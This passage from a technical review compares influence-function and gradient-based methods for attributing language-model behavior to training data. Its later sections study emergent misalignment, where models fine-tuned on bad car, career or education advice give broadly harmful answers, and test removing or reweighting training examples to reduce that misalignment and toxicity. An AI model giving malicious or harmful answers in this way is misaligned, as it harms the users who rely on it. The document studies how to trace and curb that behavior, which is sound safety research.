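and use the covariance between the two losses as the score. The second term keeps the samples near the trained parameters θ₀. The link with influence functions is simple if the training loss is quadratic around a minimum at θ₀. The samples then have a normal distribution with covariance matrix (H + γI)⁻¹, where H is the Hessian of the summed loss. To first order, each loss changes by its gradient times the change in the parameters, so their covariance is

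∇q(θ₀)ᵀ (H + γI)⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ₀)

This is the damped influence score, with γ as the damping constant. When the loss isn't quadratic, the covariance also reflects higher-order features of the loss. The method doesn't require separate layers or Kronecker products and works for any differentiable architecture.

In retraining tests with a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, Kreer and colleagues' method matched EK-FAC within the margin of error, though EK-FAC was about five times as fast. Both did better than TRAK and gradient similarity. When Kreer and colleagues fine-tuned a 14-million-parameter language model, their method did worse than EK-FAC, which they attribute to difficulty sampling from the distribution. The sampler takes noisy gradient steps, and nobody knows how to choose its settings reliably for language models.

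For the largest models timed, with up to 2.8 billion parameters, sampling was about a hundred times as fast as EK-FAC. That comparison involved only 400 training sequences and 18 queries, too few to make EK-FAC's preparation worthwhile, and it did not include retraining. Sampling takes more compute as the dataset grows, because every sample of the parameters requires a new forward pass over all the training examples and queries. With the 2,000 samples used in the timing test, scoring a whole pretraining corpus would take 2,000 passes through it.

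Sampling noise also limits how far down a ranking can be trusted. Even if the 2,000 samples were independent, an example unrelated to the query would typically have a correlation of about 0.02 with it by chance, and the highest correlation among 5,900 unrelated examples would be around 0.08. Successive samples from one run are not independent, so the real noise is greater. An example with a weak effect could easily rank below some that have none.

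## Pretraining tests with known sources

Testing an attribution method on hundreds of retrained models is practical for small networks and fine-tuning, but rarely for pretraining. Researchers can instead arrange the training data so that they know in advance where an ability comes from. Sindlinger and colleagues removed the sentences that contain a particular grammatical pattern or fact and trained a second model on the rest. For the test items that only the first model got right, they checked whether the attribution method pointed to the removed sentences.

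### Removing a grammatical pattern

They trained GPT-2-type models on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens of English, with one pass through the data. The largest model has 356 million parameters. They studied four patterns:

- Reflexives have to match the noun they refer to, as in "The boy hurt himself" and not "The boy hurt herself".
- Negative polarity items, such as "anymore", need a context such as negation, as in "I'm not playing anymore".
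- Existential "there" accepts some quantifiers but not others. "There are few cars" is correct, but "There are all cars" is not.
- Wh-island effects keep a question word next to its noun, as in "Which girls ran?" and not "Which ran girls?"

Each test item is a minimal pair, a correct sentence and an incorrect one that differ as little as possible. A model passes if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing would pass half the pairs. The table shows the results at 5.6 billion tokens. Only the model trained on all the data passed the "lost" pairs, and only the filtered model passed the "gained" pairs.

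| Pattern | Pairs | Accuracy, all data | Accuracy, filtered data | Lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexives | 1,000 | 75.0% | 49.9% | 354 | 103 |
| Negative polarity items | 100 | 86.0% | 54.0% | 33 | 1 |
| Existential "there" | 1,000 | 98.1% | 91.3% | 69 | 1 |
| Wh-islands | 1,000 | 58.7% | 44.5% | 191 | 49 |

Filtering reduced accuracy to near or below chance for three patterns, but the model kept most of its ability with existential "there". One reason may be that the filter missed 22 percent of such sentences in a hand-checked sample. Sindlinger and colleagues therefore ran the attribution test only on the lost pairs.

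The gained pairs suggest that some of these losses are due to chance. The two models start from the same initialization but see their data in different orders, and there is only one run of each, so a second run on the full data might also have lost some of the 354 reflexive pairs. At 68 million tokens, filtering out reflexives lost 276 pairs and gained 312, so there is no sign that the model had learned the pattern from the filtered sentences. Yet attribution found reflexive sentences more precisely for models with small token budgets than for the one with the largest. Several training seeds per dataset would help separate real losses from noise.

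### Precision by method

A sentence about injured boys could influence both "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". To remove such shared effects, Sindlinger and colleagues ranked training sentences by the influence contrast:

contrast(z) = score(z, correct sentence) − score(z, incorrect sentence)

Using the correct sentence alone, without the contrast, gives similar precision for existential "there" and wh-islands but much lower precision for reflexives and negative polarity items.

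The search covered a sample of five million training sentences in which the pattern was as common as in the full corpus. Gradient similarity, TrackStar and K-FAC used the same compression, to 4,096 numbers per weight matrix, and the same normalization to unit length, so they differ only in the curvature matrix. The table gives precision at 10 in percent, where a hit is a sentence the filter had marked.

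| Pattern | Gradient similarity | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexives | 11.9 | 20.1 | 30.3 |
| Negative polarity items | 34.5 | 45.2 | 50.9 |
| Existential "there" | 76.7 | 77.8 | 85.5 |
| Wh-islands | 37.1 | 15.4 | 50.4 |
| Average | 40.1 | 39.6 | 54.3 |

K-FAC did best on every pattern. Gradient similarity was more than twice as precise as TrackStar on wh-islands and had nearly the same average, although the paper calls it consistently the weakest. It may do poorly on other patterns because it responds to form. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) found in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* that gradients aligned more by answer format than by task.

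The three methods agree more on some patterns than on others. Their precision differs by at most 9 percentage points on existential "there", but K-FAC and TrackStar differ by 35 points on wh-islands. A possible but untested explanation for this gap is TrackStar's query mixture, which reduces the weight of directions that many queries share. If all the queries are wh-questions, the shared directions include the pattern that the search is meant to find.

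The absolute numbers depend on the accuracy of the filters and on the rule for passing a pair. The wh-island filter had a precision and a recall of only 0.62, so the 50.4 percent measures agreement with a rough label. When Sindlinger and colleagues adjusted each sentence's log-probability for length, K-FAC's precision rose to 46.2 percent on reflexives and fell to 27.5 percent on negative polarity items, where only eight queries were left. The order of the three methods stayed the same.

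### Three ways to apply K-FAC

K-FAC was designed for full-size gradients, which take up too much space to store for millions of sentences. The paper's appendix compares three solutions, all of which use the small matrices A and S that K-FAC fits for each layer. The sketched and fused schemes transform a layer's gradient V into S^(−1/2) V A^(−1/2), the whitening step that TrackStar also uses.

- **Batched.** This scheme, from Grosse and colleagues, applies the inverse curvature to the queries and stores a compact low-rank version of each result, here of rank 32. One pass over the training gradients can then score a whole batch of queries. More queries require more passes.
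- **Sketched.** This scheme whitens every training gradient at full size, compresses it with a random projection and stores the result for later queries. Because whitening comes before compression, the scheme can also use EK-FAC's corrected eigenvalues.
- **Fused.** This scheme multiplies the whitening and projection matrices together in advance, so it never forms the full whitened gradient. EK-FAC's corrected eigenvalues don't split into one factor for A and one for S, so only plain K-FAC works. The main results use this scheme.

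The fused scheme also changes the damping. Suppose the eigenvalues of A and S both average 1 and the damping multiplier is 0.1. The sketched scheme adds 0.1 to each product of an eigenvalue of A and an eigenvalue of S, while the fused scheme adds 0.1 to each eigenvalue before multiplying. If both eigenvalues are close to zero, the damped curvature is about 0.01 in the fused scheme and 0.1 in the sketched scheme. If one is 10 and the other is close to zero, it is about 1.01 in the fused scheme and still about 0.1 in the sketched scheme. The two schemes therefore weight the same directions differently, even with the same multiplier.

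Sindlinger and colleagues compared the sketched and fused schemes on all the lost pairs, using 500,000 sentences per pattern. The table shows precision at 10 as a percentage.

| Method | Damping | Reflexives | Existential "there" | Wh-islands | Polarity items | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC, sketched | 0.01 | 35.3 | 88.8 | 48.5 | 48.8 | 55.4 |
| EK-FAC, sketched | 0.1 | 37.3 | 90.0 | 48.1 | 48.8 | 56.1 |
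| K-FAC, sketched | 0.01 | 35.7 | 86.8 | 47.6 | 50.0 | 55.0 |
| K-FAC, sketched | 0.1 | 37.6 | 88.8 | 48.1 | 49.1 | 55.9 |
| K-FAC, fused | 0.01 | 32.2 | 82.9 | 47.2 | 48.5 | 52.7 |
| K-FAC, fused | 0.1 | 33.6 | 86.5 | 46.8 | 49.4 | 54.1 |

Of the three changes, correcting the eigenvalues made the least difference, though it takes another pass over the data. It raised mean precision by 0.2 points at the higher damping and 0.4 at the lower. On polarity items at the higher damping, K-FAC led EK-FAC by one sentence out of 330. Increasing the damping tenfold raised the mean by 0.7 to 1.4 points, and using the sketched scheme instead of the fused one raised it by about 2.

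The rankings show the same order of importance. Within a scheme, K-FAC and EK-FAC had rank correlations of at least 0.97. The sketched and fused schemes correlated at 0.90 to 0.97. The batched scheme correlated with the others at 0.20 to 0.75, yet its precision was at most 6 points below the best scheme's. The comparison with the batched scheme used only 16 query pairs per pattern, so these figures are rough.

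Such different rankings can have similar precision because the correlations cover only sentences that carry the pattern. Precision at 10 depends on whether those sentences rank above all the others, so their order among themselves doesn't affect it. A correlation of 0.20 is a serious disagreement for someone who wants to know which sentence mattered most, and the experiment doesn't show which ranking is more accurate.

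The low-rank step may cause the disagreement. The influence contrast is the difference between the scores for two nearly identical sentences, so an error that is small relative to either score can be large relative to the contrast. Grosse and colleagues reported only a small error from this step, but they did not use minimal-pair contrasts.

### Why correcting the eigenvalues made little difference

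Correcting the eigenvalues did help in Hong and colleagues' digit networks and in Wang and colleagues' work on inverse-Hessian-vector products. The pretraining result doesn't necessarily contradict this, because the experiments differ in several ways.

The digit experiments used no damping, whereas Sindlinger and colleagues set it to a tenth or a hundredth of the average eigenvalue. Suppose the average is 1 and K-FAC estimates an eigenvalue of 0.001 as 0.01. Without damping, that direction gets a tenth of its proper weight. With damping, its weight is too low by only 8 percent at 0.1 and by 45 percent at 0.01. If damping were the whole explanation, EK-FAC's advantage should have grown noticeably at the lower setting, but it grew only from 0.2 to 0.4 points.

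Normalizing the whitened gradients also hides errors that affect only their length. Such errors can lower the LDS of unnormalized scores, because the LDS depends on the relative sizes of the examples' scores.

Compressing the gradients adds noise that neither version of K-FAC can remove. The largest weight matrices in these models have about four million entries, and the projection reduces each of their gradients to 4,096 numbers. In *dattri-LLM*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested another gradient-based method by deleting single training sequences from runs of three language models with 124 million to seven billion parameters. For all three models, the method predicted the resulting changes in loss better when it kept 8,192 gradient entries per layer than when it kept 512.

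The measures of success also differ. Better eigenvalues could raise the LDS by improving thousands of scores in the middle of the ranking without moving any sentence into the top ten. Precision at 10 also counts any sentence with the right pattern as a success.

The models also differ in size, architecture and data, and no experiment has changed these factors one at a time. The pretraining result is a good reason to skip the extra pass in a similar search, but it isn't evidence that K-FAC's eigenvalues are accurate.

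### Facts and word matching

For facts, Sindlinger and colleagues used relations between two entities, such as Warsaw and Poland. They counted a fact as learned if the model ranked the right answer first in three differently worded templates. They tested the largest grammar model and another model trained on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia, using only facts whose entities appear together in at least ten training sentences.

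Filtering had a smaller effect on facts than on grammar. Accuracy fell from 18.8 to 15.1 percent for the first model and from 20.5 to 17.3 percent for the Wikipedia model, which lost 261 facts and gained 158. Some gains plausibly came from removing text about wrong answers. With little training text about Warsaw, for instance, a model is less likely to name it instead of Prague as the capital of the Czech Republic.

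TrackStar was the most precise method on facts, with K-FAC close behind and gradient similarity last. The highest precision at 10 was 35 percent for the first model and 26 percent for the Wikipedia model. These numbers are lowered by counting sentences that mention only one of the two entities as misses, even though the filter also removed many such sentences and their removal may have caused the loss. They are raised by the choice of search set, which included all the relevant sentences but only five million others, making the relevant ones about 30 to 40 times as common as in the full corpora.

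#### The BM25 baseline

BM25 is a standard search formula that ranks texts by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. It doesn't use the model. Its precision on reflexives was 100 percent, which the setup almost guarantees, because contrasting "The boy hurt himself" with "The boy hurt herself" leaves only the two pronouns to search for, and the filter had marked every sentence with a reflexive pronoun. BM25 matched K-FAC on wh-islands and did worse than the best attribution method on everything else.

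The contrast puts BM25 at a disadvantage on facts. Subtracting the score for "Paris is in Germany" from the score for "Paris is in France" cancels the contribution of the word "Paris", so any sentence about France can rank at the top. BM25 did substantially better when the ranking used only the correct sentence. Chang and colleagues, who used no such contrast, found BM25 better than TrackStar at retrieving passages that state a fact.

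In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) note that earlier comparisons with BM25 conflict and that the benchmarks differ in too many ways to tell why. They fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter model on invented facts, such as a function that always returns the same value, and changed one property of the data at a time. As the number of documents per fact rose from 1 to 50, the share of the right documents that EK-FAC recovered fell from 0.70 to 0.45, and TRAK's share fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1. BM25 did well throughout because each function has a unique name.

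Yu and colleagues traced much of the problem to the loss. The gradient of the usual loss on a token is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. Once the model has learned a fact, p is close to 1, and the tokens that state the fact contribute almost nothing to the document's score. They removed this factor and averaged only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. On a dataset with 50 documents per fact and misleading documents that imitate the queries, the share recovered by the plain gradient dot product rose from 0.01 to 1.00, with no curvature correction.

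Curvature still mattered when Yu and colleagues also deleted the top-ranked documents from an existing fact-tracing dataset and retrained. With both changes in place, accuracy at the largest number of deletions fell by 46 percentage points using EK-FAC rankings and by 23 using gradient dot product rankings. With the usual loss and whole documents, it fell by 30 and 7 points, respectively.

### Relevant sentences outside the filter

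Many sentences counted as misses are related to the query, like "the boy hurt his knee" for reflexives. For negative polarity items, top-ranked sentences may contain a negation without a polarity item, or a polarity item without a negation. Most of K-FAC's top-ten misses on grammar had such a partial cue. Of its hits for reflexives, 96 percent contained the same pronoun as the query, which suggests that shared words still matter a great deal.

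For facts, 66 percent of the sentences in K-FAC's top ten on Wikipedia mentioned only one of the two entities, and 19 percent mentioned both. Others expressed the right relation about something else, such as the capital of a different country. The model may have learned from these sentences which answers are common or how a template usually continues. K-FAC could also have ranked them highly by mistake, and Sindlinger and colleagues did not retrain the model without them to check.

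Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did this for grammar in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* They trained five 67-million-parameter models on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences and used EK-FAC to rank the sentences by influence for each of 15 grammatical phenomena. From each ranking, they dropped the sentences that a filter identified as direct examples of the phenomenon and took the 60,000 most influential of the rest, about 2.5 percent of the corpus. They then trained new models without those 60,000 sentences, keeping the initialization and data order the same. They used different minimal pairs for ranking and testing.

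Removing these sentences lowered accuracy more than removing random sentences of similar length and word frequency did, for all 15 phenomena and all five initializations. The extra drop ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. The table gives mean accuracy in percent for four of the phenomena.

| Phenomenon | All data | Random removed | BM25's choice removed | EK-FAC's choice removed |
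|---|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner-noun agreement | 94.1 | 94.2 | 94.2 | 85.6 |
| Existential "there" | 96.4 | 96.8 | 96.7 | 92.4 |
| Superlative quantifiers | 74.6 | 72.5 | 74.3 | 40.1 |
| Reflexive reconstruction | 55.4 | 50.7 | 58.7 | 6.3 |

The sentences that BM25 chose mattered little, so EK-FAC found something that shared vocabulary does not capture. Removing the sentences that EK-FAC chose for one phenomenon lowered accuracy on that phenomenon by a median of 11.4 points, but on another phenomenon by only 0.3, which would not happen if EK-FAC had merely found generally useful text.

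Five phenomena had enough direct examples for Dai and colleagues to remove 60,000 of them, which did less damage than removing the indirect examples that EK-FAC ranked highest. This doesn't show that indirect evidence matters more, because the direct examples were picked at random and the indirect ones came from the top of a ranking. EK-FAC tended to rank direct examples higher. For existential "there", direct examples made up 90 percent of the 100 most influential sentences but only 1.2 percent of the corpus.

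The largest drops are hard to interpret. In the reconstruction test, the model must prefer "It's herself who Karen criticized" to "It's herself who criticized Karen". An accuracy of 6.3 percent means the model nearly always prefers the wrong version, since a model with no preference would score about 50 percent. Removing the sentences that most favored the correct version may have left the model more influenced by those that favored the wrong one. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that, for phenomena the models had barely learned, the removal may just shift preferences tied to the wording of the test templates.

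They built EK-FAC from the observed labels, which makes it an approximation of the empirical Fisher. To check whether this mattered, they ranked 500,000 sentences by influence on determiner-noun agreement, once with this version and once with a true Fisher version. The rank correlation was 0.998, and the two rankings shared 97 percent of their top 60,000 sentences. The empirical Fisher can reverse a ranking when few examples share a direction, but here thousands of sentences probably shared each one, and the damping was a tenth of each layer's average eigenvalue. The check covers only one phenomenon, and the top ten sentences could still differ because the overlap was measured over such a large share of the ranking.

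The five initializations make this evidence stronger than a single run would, though all five models saw the data in the same order. The retraining took about 5,700 GPU-hours, compared with 190 for the attribution. Dai and colleagues did not retrain without the sentences that gradient similarity or K-FAC would have chosen. Their experiment therefore supports using EK-FAC to find influential text but does not show how much of its success comes from the curvature correction.

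## Finding the fine-tuning examples behind misaligned behavior

In the pretraining tests, a filter defined the right answer in advance. No filter can do that for the bad career advice, because all 5,900 examples are bad and the model's harmful answers are mostly about other subjects. Paulo and colleagues therefore tested their rankings by removing the examples with the highest or lowest scores, fine-tuning the model again and measuring how often it gave harmful answers. EK-FAC identified examples that affected this rate, but gradient similarity did almost as well.

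### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on narrowly harmful data can lead to broadly harmful behavior, which is called emergent misalignment. Researchers discovered this when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on deliberately insecure code and the model began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026) extended the finding to other kinds of training and created the bad-advice datasets that Paulo and colleagues used.

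One explanation is that the model already has something like a harmful persona from earlier training, and strengthening it is an easy way to lower the loss on bad advice. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* reports that models can learn the narrow task by itself, but that the general solution is more stable and more efficient. Experts in a pre-registered survey failed to predict that models would generalize this way. If the persona explanation is right, a training example can be influential because it strengthens the persona, even if it doesn't resemble the harmful answer.

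### What happened when examples were removed

Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B for one pass through each of three datasets of bad advice, about cars, careers and education. They trained a rank-32 LoRA adapter on all linear layers. A judge model, Qwen 3 32B, scored each answer from 0 to 9, and answers below 3 counted as misaligned. Before fine-tuning, the judge rated more than 95 percent of the model's answers as aligned.

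The table shows the results of removing 1,180 examples, a fifth of the career advice. Each rate is an average over 12 models, trained from four initializations with three data orders each.

| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random fifth | about 45% |
| Most influential fifth | about 40% |
| Least influential fifth | almost 55% |
| Fifth that WildGuard rated most harmful | no significant change |
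| Fifth that WildGuard rated least harmful | about 47% |

Each average covers 440 answers from each of 12 models, so sampling the answers gives it a standard error of up to 0.7 percentage points. Differences between training runs add to that error, but changes of 5 and 10 points are probably too large to be noise. Training for fewer steps doesn't explain them either, since repeating some of the remaining examples to make up the missing steps hardly changed the results. Ranking the examples by training loss or length had little or no predictive value.

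The query used the same 44 questions as the evaluation, so the ranking could have been specific to them, but a query built from only 22 of them worked about as well on the full set. The absolute rates call for more caution because *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* finds that lengthening the prompts in the standard benchmark substantially changes the measured misalignment. Comparisons between models that answered the same questions are safer.

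#### Training on a small part of the data

The difference between influential and uninfluential examples was clearer when only a few examples were kept. One selection of 295 examples, 5 percent of the data, produced a misalignment rate of up to 60 percent, while another produced only 20 percent. Even a random 5 percent led to slightly more misalignment than the full dataset.

Training on 1 percent of the examples had little effect at first, but at a batch size of 16, those 59 examples make only four training steps, and the learning rate warmed up over ten. When Paulo and colleagues repeated the examples to keep the number of steps constant, the most influential 1 percent restored most of the misalignment, while the least influential 1 percent barely raised it.

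They also divided the ranking into ten equal parts and trained on each part separately. Compared with a random tenth, the most influential tenth raised the misalignment rate by about 20 points and the least influential tenth lowered it by about 20. The rate generally fell from the most to the least influential tenth, though not at every step, so the scores are informative about the middle of the ranking as well as the extremes.

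These results show that examples do not each add a fixed amount of misalignment, since a random twentieth of the data can have as much effect as all of it. Training an aligned model on 5 percent of the data, chosen from the least influential examples, still makes it misaligned, yet removing the least influential examples from the full dataset raises misalignment. Both can be true because an influence score describes an example's effect on the finished model. An example of mildly bad advice might push a well-behaved model toward harmful answers, but move a model that already gives brazenly bad advice back toward milder answers.

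Part of the difference also arises because the least influential fifth of the examples was less effective at teaching the narrow task of giving bad advice. Fine-tuning on that fifth lowered the rate of bad answers within the training domain from about 95 percent to slightly below 80 percent.

### Comparison with a harmfulness classifier

WildGuard is a language model trained to recognize harmful requests and responses. It classified every example of bad advice as unsafe, so Paulo and colleagues ranked the examples by the log-probability it assigned to that label. This ranking separated the examples less well than influence scores did. The researchers note that the log-probabilities were not calibrated for this task and that a better harmfulness baseline may exist.

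Another language model rated the examples on qualities such as wrongness, subtlety and overconfidence. Wrongness and overconfidence correlated moderately with influence, but choosing examples by these ratings changed misalignment less than choosing them by EK-FAC did. The ratings may fall short because examples that give similar advice can differ in influence. One of the ten most influential examples tells a digital strategist to avoid formal education and post on social media at random, while one of the ten least influential tells a would-be urban farmer not to bother with formal education and to start planting in the backyard. The difference in influence may come from how absurd or absolute the advice sounds.

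WildGuard was better than EK-FAC at telling good advice from bad in a dataset with equal amounts of each. It scored a randomly chosen bad example above a randomly chosen good one 99.98 percent of the time, compared with 91.71 percent for EK-FAC. But removing the fifth of the data that EK-FAC ranked highest led to slightly less misalignment than removing WildGuard's top fifth. A method can therefore be worse at recognizing bad data and still be as good at finding the bad data that contributes to misalignment. An earlier version of the project, by Jaburi and colleagues (2025), had already filtered training data by influence. Quirke and colleagues report that this filtering reduced emergent misalignment as much as WildGuard did, and in some cases more. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) later separated harmful from harmless examples in real data as well, according to Paulo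 and colleagues.

Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, got a much less favorable result for EK-FAC. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations, then used each method's ranking to remove half of the mixture before retraining. The probe in the table is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activations. The activation method compares how fine-tuning changed the activations on each document with how it changed them on the test queries.

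| Method | Bad examples removed, of 6,000 | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0 | 18.72% |
| Random | 3,019 | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.15% |
| Activation method | 4,058 | 6.14% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.65% |
| Language model judge | 5,837 | 0.00% |

EK-FAC removed more of the bad examples than the activation method but reduced misalignment much less, so it apparently missed more of the examples that contributed most to misalignment. If each rate comes from one model's 800 answers, EK-FAC's lead over random removal is only about one standard error. The two experiments used different data, removal fractions and probably queries, so it isn't clear why EK-FAC did well in one and badly in the other. The judge's perfect result also depends on bad financial advice being easy to tell apart from ordinary conversation. When every example is bad, as in the career dataset, such a judge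 can't rely on that contrast.

Some behaviors may have no small set of responsible fine-tuning examples. Rosser and Lee also fine-tuned an earlier version of OLMo 3 7B on about 25,000 examples of ordinary assistant data and tried to remove seven behaviors, such as telling users that their feelings are valid. Only about 0.2 percent of the documents combined the word "valid" with words like "feelings", but removing the 10 percent that each method ranked highest did not reduce this behavior. Filtering reliably weakened only the refusal of harmful requests. Most of the other behaviors appeared even after training on coding problems alone. Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had learned them before fine-tuning and that fine-tuning only brought them out. An attribution method would still rank the fine-tuning examples in that case.

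### Why curvature made little difference

Paulo and colleagues ran the removal test with both EK-FAC and gradient similarity on all three bad-advice datasets. EK-FAC produced a slightly larger gap than gradient similarity between removing the most influential fifth and removing the least influential fifth. They did not test why the difference between the methods was small, but several features of the experiment could have reduced it.

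The comparison between EK-FAC and gradient similarity may not isolate the effect of curvature. The paper's gradient similarity is the cosine between two gradients after a 256-dimensional random projection of each module's gradients. It is unclear from the paper whether EK-FAC also used the cosine and the projection. If it used neither, the two methods differ in normalization and projection as well as curvature, and the benefit of normalization could have offset gradient similarity's lack of a curvature correction. In Chang and colleagues' fact-tracing experiments, switching from dot products to cosines helped far more than adding curvature did.

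If EK-FAC did use the projection, that compression may have hidden some of its advantage. In a layer with 4,096 inputs, one of the adapter's two thin matrices has 131,072 weights, and reducing its gradient to 256 numbers mixes steep and flat directions. A curvature matrix estimated after this step can't be used to correct them separately. Correcting the full gradient before compressing it avoids the mixing, but the compression still adds noise of about 0.06 to a typical cosine within one module, which partly averages out over the model's many modules.

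Using only the adapter's gradients loses nothing here, but EK-FAC doesn't capture the flat direction that every LoRA adapter has. An accurate curvature matrix might therefore have improved the ranking more than EK-FAC did. Heavy damping would also make the two methods more similar, but the paper doesn't give the damping constant.

Paulo and colleagues' query compared each answer with others to the same question, which may already have made part of the curvature correction. Features that nearly all answers share, such as tone, tend to lie in steep directions. The inverse curvature matrix gives these directions less weight, and so does the comparison. In the earlier example with curvatures of 100 and 1, the query gradient was (1, 1), and the plain dot product wrongly ranked A = (10, 0) above B = (0, 1). If the comparison shrinks the query's steep component from 1 to 0.05, the dot product is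 0.5 for A and 1 for B, so gradient similarity ranks B first without a curvature correction. A query based on a single answer would not have this advantage.

Finally, removing a fifth of the data is a coarse test, because the order within the top 1,180 examples does not affect the result. The dataset is also redundant, as the effect of a random 5 percent shows, so the remaining examples can make up for much of what a good ranking removes. Training on the highest-scoring 1 percent would probably distinguish the two methods better.

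### Do the two methods blame the same examples?

Paulo and colleagues write that gradient similarity largely agrees with EK-FAC, but they base this on retraining results. They don't report how many examples both methods rank in the top fifth, or the rank correlation between the methods' scores.

Two methods can rank very different examples highly even if removing either set has a similar effect on the model. Suppose that 2,360 of the 5,900 examples promote harmful answers equally strongly and the others don't promote them at all. One method could place half of these 2,360 examples in its top fifth, and another method could place the other half in its own. Removing either fifth would then have the same effect, although they share no examples. Someone who only wants a safer model could use either list, but someone who wants to know why the model became misaligned could draw different conclusions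 from each, especially if one half consists of advice to lie and the other of advice to skip training courses.

In the paper, the scores from two fine-tuning runs that differed only in random seed had a rank correlation of 0.75 to 0.85. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.8 means that the top fifths of the two runs share about two thirds of their examples. About 400 of the 1,180 examples in one run's top fifth would then be missing from the other's. The paper doesn't compare EK-FAC with gradient similarity on the same run, but if their scores also had a correlation of 0.8, changing the curvature matrix would matter about as much as changing the seed.

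Quirke and colleagues recommend unrolled differentiation when the exact order of the examples matters or when safety filtering demands high accuracy. Paulo and colleagues did not use it. Applying it to the same fine-tuning run would help show which of the two rankings is closer to the truth, at least for that run.

### Pruning preference data

*Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (Fein and Aranguiz-Dias, 2025) compares the lists of training examples produced with and without curvature. It studies a reward model, which learns from human choices between pairs of texts to score the preferred text higher. These choices are often noisy, so removing bad pairs might improve the model.

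They trained an adapter for a one-billion-parameter language model on about 8,500 pairs of short summaries. They computed each pair's average influence on the loss for 100 validation pairs, using the Hessian, damping of 0.01 and the conjugate gradient solver. They ranked the training pairs by this average and, separately, by gradient similarity. They then removed the most harmful or most helpful pairs according to each ranking and retrained.

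| Pairs removed | With curvature | Gradient similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Most harmful 10% | accuracy rises by 1.5% | about the same as random removal |
| Most helpful 30% | accuracy falls to about 56% | accuracy falls to chance |

Fein and Aranguiz-Dias conclude that curvature is important for finding harmful examples but less so for helpful ones. The evidence that it's important for harmful ones is weak. With 1,000 test pairs, an accuracy of around 60 percent has a standard error of about 1.5 points, and Fein and Aranguiz-Dias acknowledge that the gain over training on all the data isn't statistically significant. The two methods also agreed strongly on which pairs were worst. If both removed mostly the same pairs, the difference in accuracy has to come from the few they didn't share, or from noise.

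The result for helpful examples is clearer, because removing the list chosen by gradient similarity lowered accuracy by about 6 points more than removing the other list. The two lists overlapped barely more than chance would predict, yet removing either one lowered accuracy, so both methods found data that mattered but chose largely different examples.

Fein and Aranguiz-Dias suggest that this pattern arises because helpful examples lie in flat parts of parameter space, where the inverse Hessian is close to the identity matrix. If so, the two methods should rank the helpful examples almost identically, but they don't.

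A noisy solver is another possible explanation. Conjugate gradient assumes the matrix stays the same between steps, but Fein and Aranguiz-Dias estimated each step from a new batch of only 20 training pairs. They also used the full Hessian, whose eigenvalues may not all be positive even with damping of 0.01. Their experiment therefore compares gradient similarity with an imperfect curvature correction. Repeating it with EK-FAC, or with a Gauss-Newton solver that tolerates noise, would show whether curvature itself makes helpful examples harder to find.

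### Weighting examples for activation steering

Influence scores can also guide activation steering, which doesn't require removing data or retraining. Steering makes a concept such as toxicity more or less prominent by changing a model's internal activations while it generates text. The usual approach collects activations from texts with and without the concept and learns a map from one group to the other, weighting every text equally. *Steering by Influence* instead gives more weight to texts with a high EK-FAC influence on the concept, measured with a query that contrasts short completions expressing the concept with similar ones that don't.

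The paper tests these weights with two existing steering methods, Act and LinEAS. The table shows a judge model's toxicity ratings for text from two small language models after steering, and the two models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Each cell gives the result with equal weights, then with influence weights.

| Model | Steering method | Toxicity | MMLU accuracy |
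|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Act | 8.3% → 3.1% | 52.4% → 43.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | LinEAS | 9.5% → 1.8% | 52.0% → 52.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Act | 25.7% → 17.7% | 51.7% → 27.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | LinEAS | 10.1% → 5.2% | 55.4% → 55.4% |

With LinEAS, the influence weights cut toxicity by about half in the Llama model and by about four fifths in the Gemma model, without reducing MMLU accuracy. They also reduced toxicity with Act, but the Llama model's MMLU accuracy fell almost to the 25 percent expected from guessing. Results for other concepts were mixed. When used to make the Llama model write about everyday objects, influence weights improved LinEAS but made Act fail almost completely.

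These results support weighting the texts, but they don't show that curvature caused the improvement. The baseline weighted all texts equally, and weighting them by gradient similarity might have improved steering just as much. Running the same code with damping heavy enough to reduce the influence score to gradient similarity could test this. The curvature estimate may also be rough, because it comes from 100 extracts of Wikipedia articles used in place of the models' training data.

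The paper also compares the influence ranking with a ranking by how closely each text's activations match the concept. For toxicity in the Gemma model, the rank correlation was 0.317. The two rankings contain different information, but they differ in more than curvature, since one uses gradients and the other doesn't. The paper doesn't test how well steering works with weights from the activation ranking.

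### Different models, different examples

Paulo and colleagues repeated the removal test on ten other Qwen and Llama models, with about 1 to 14 billion parameters. They used gradient similarity because it is much faster than EK-FAC. In tests by Quirke and colleagues on one machine with eight GPUs, plain gradient dot products worked for models with up to 72 billion parameters, while EK-FAC worked for models with up to 14 billion.

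All ten models became misaligned, and in each, removing the most influential fifth of the fine-tuning examples led to less misalignment than removing the least influential fifth. But the influence rankings differed between models. Most rank correlations between models were between 0.3 and 0.6 on the automotive advice, and some were negative on the career and education advice. Rankings from two runs of the same model correlate much more strongly, so random variation between runs can't explain most of the difference.

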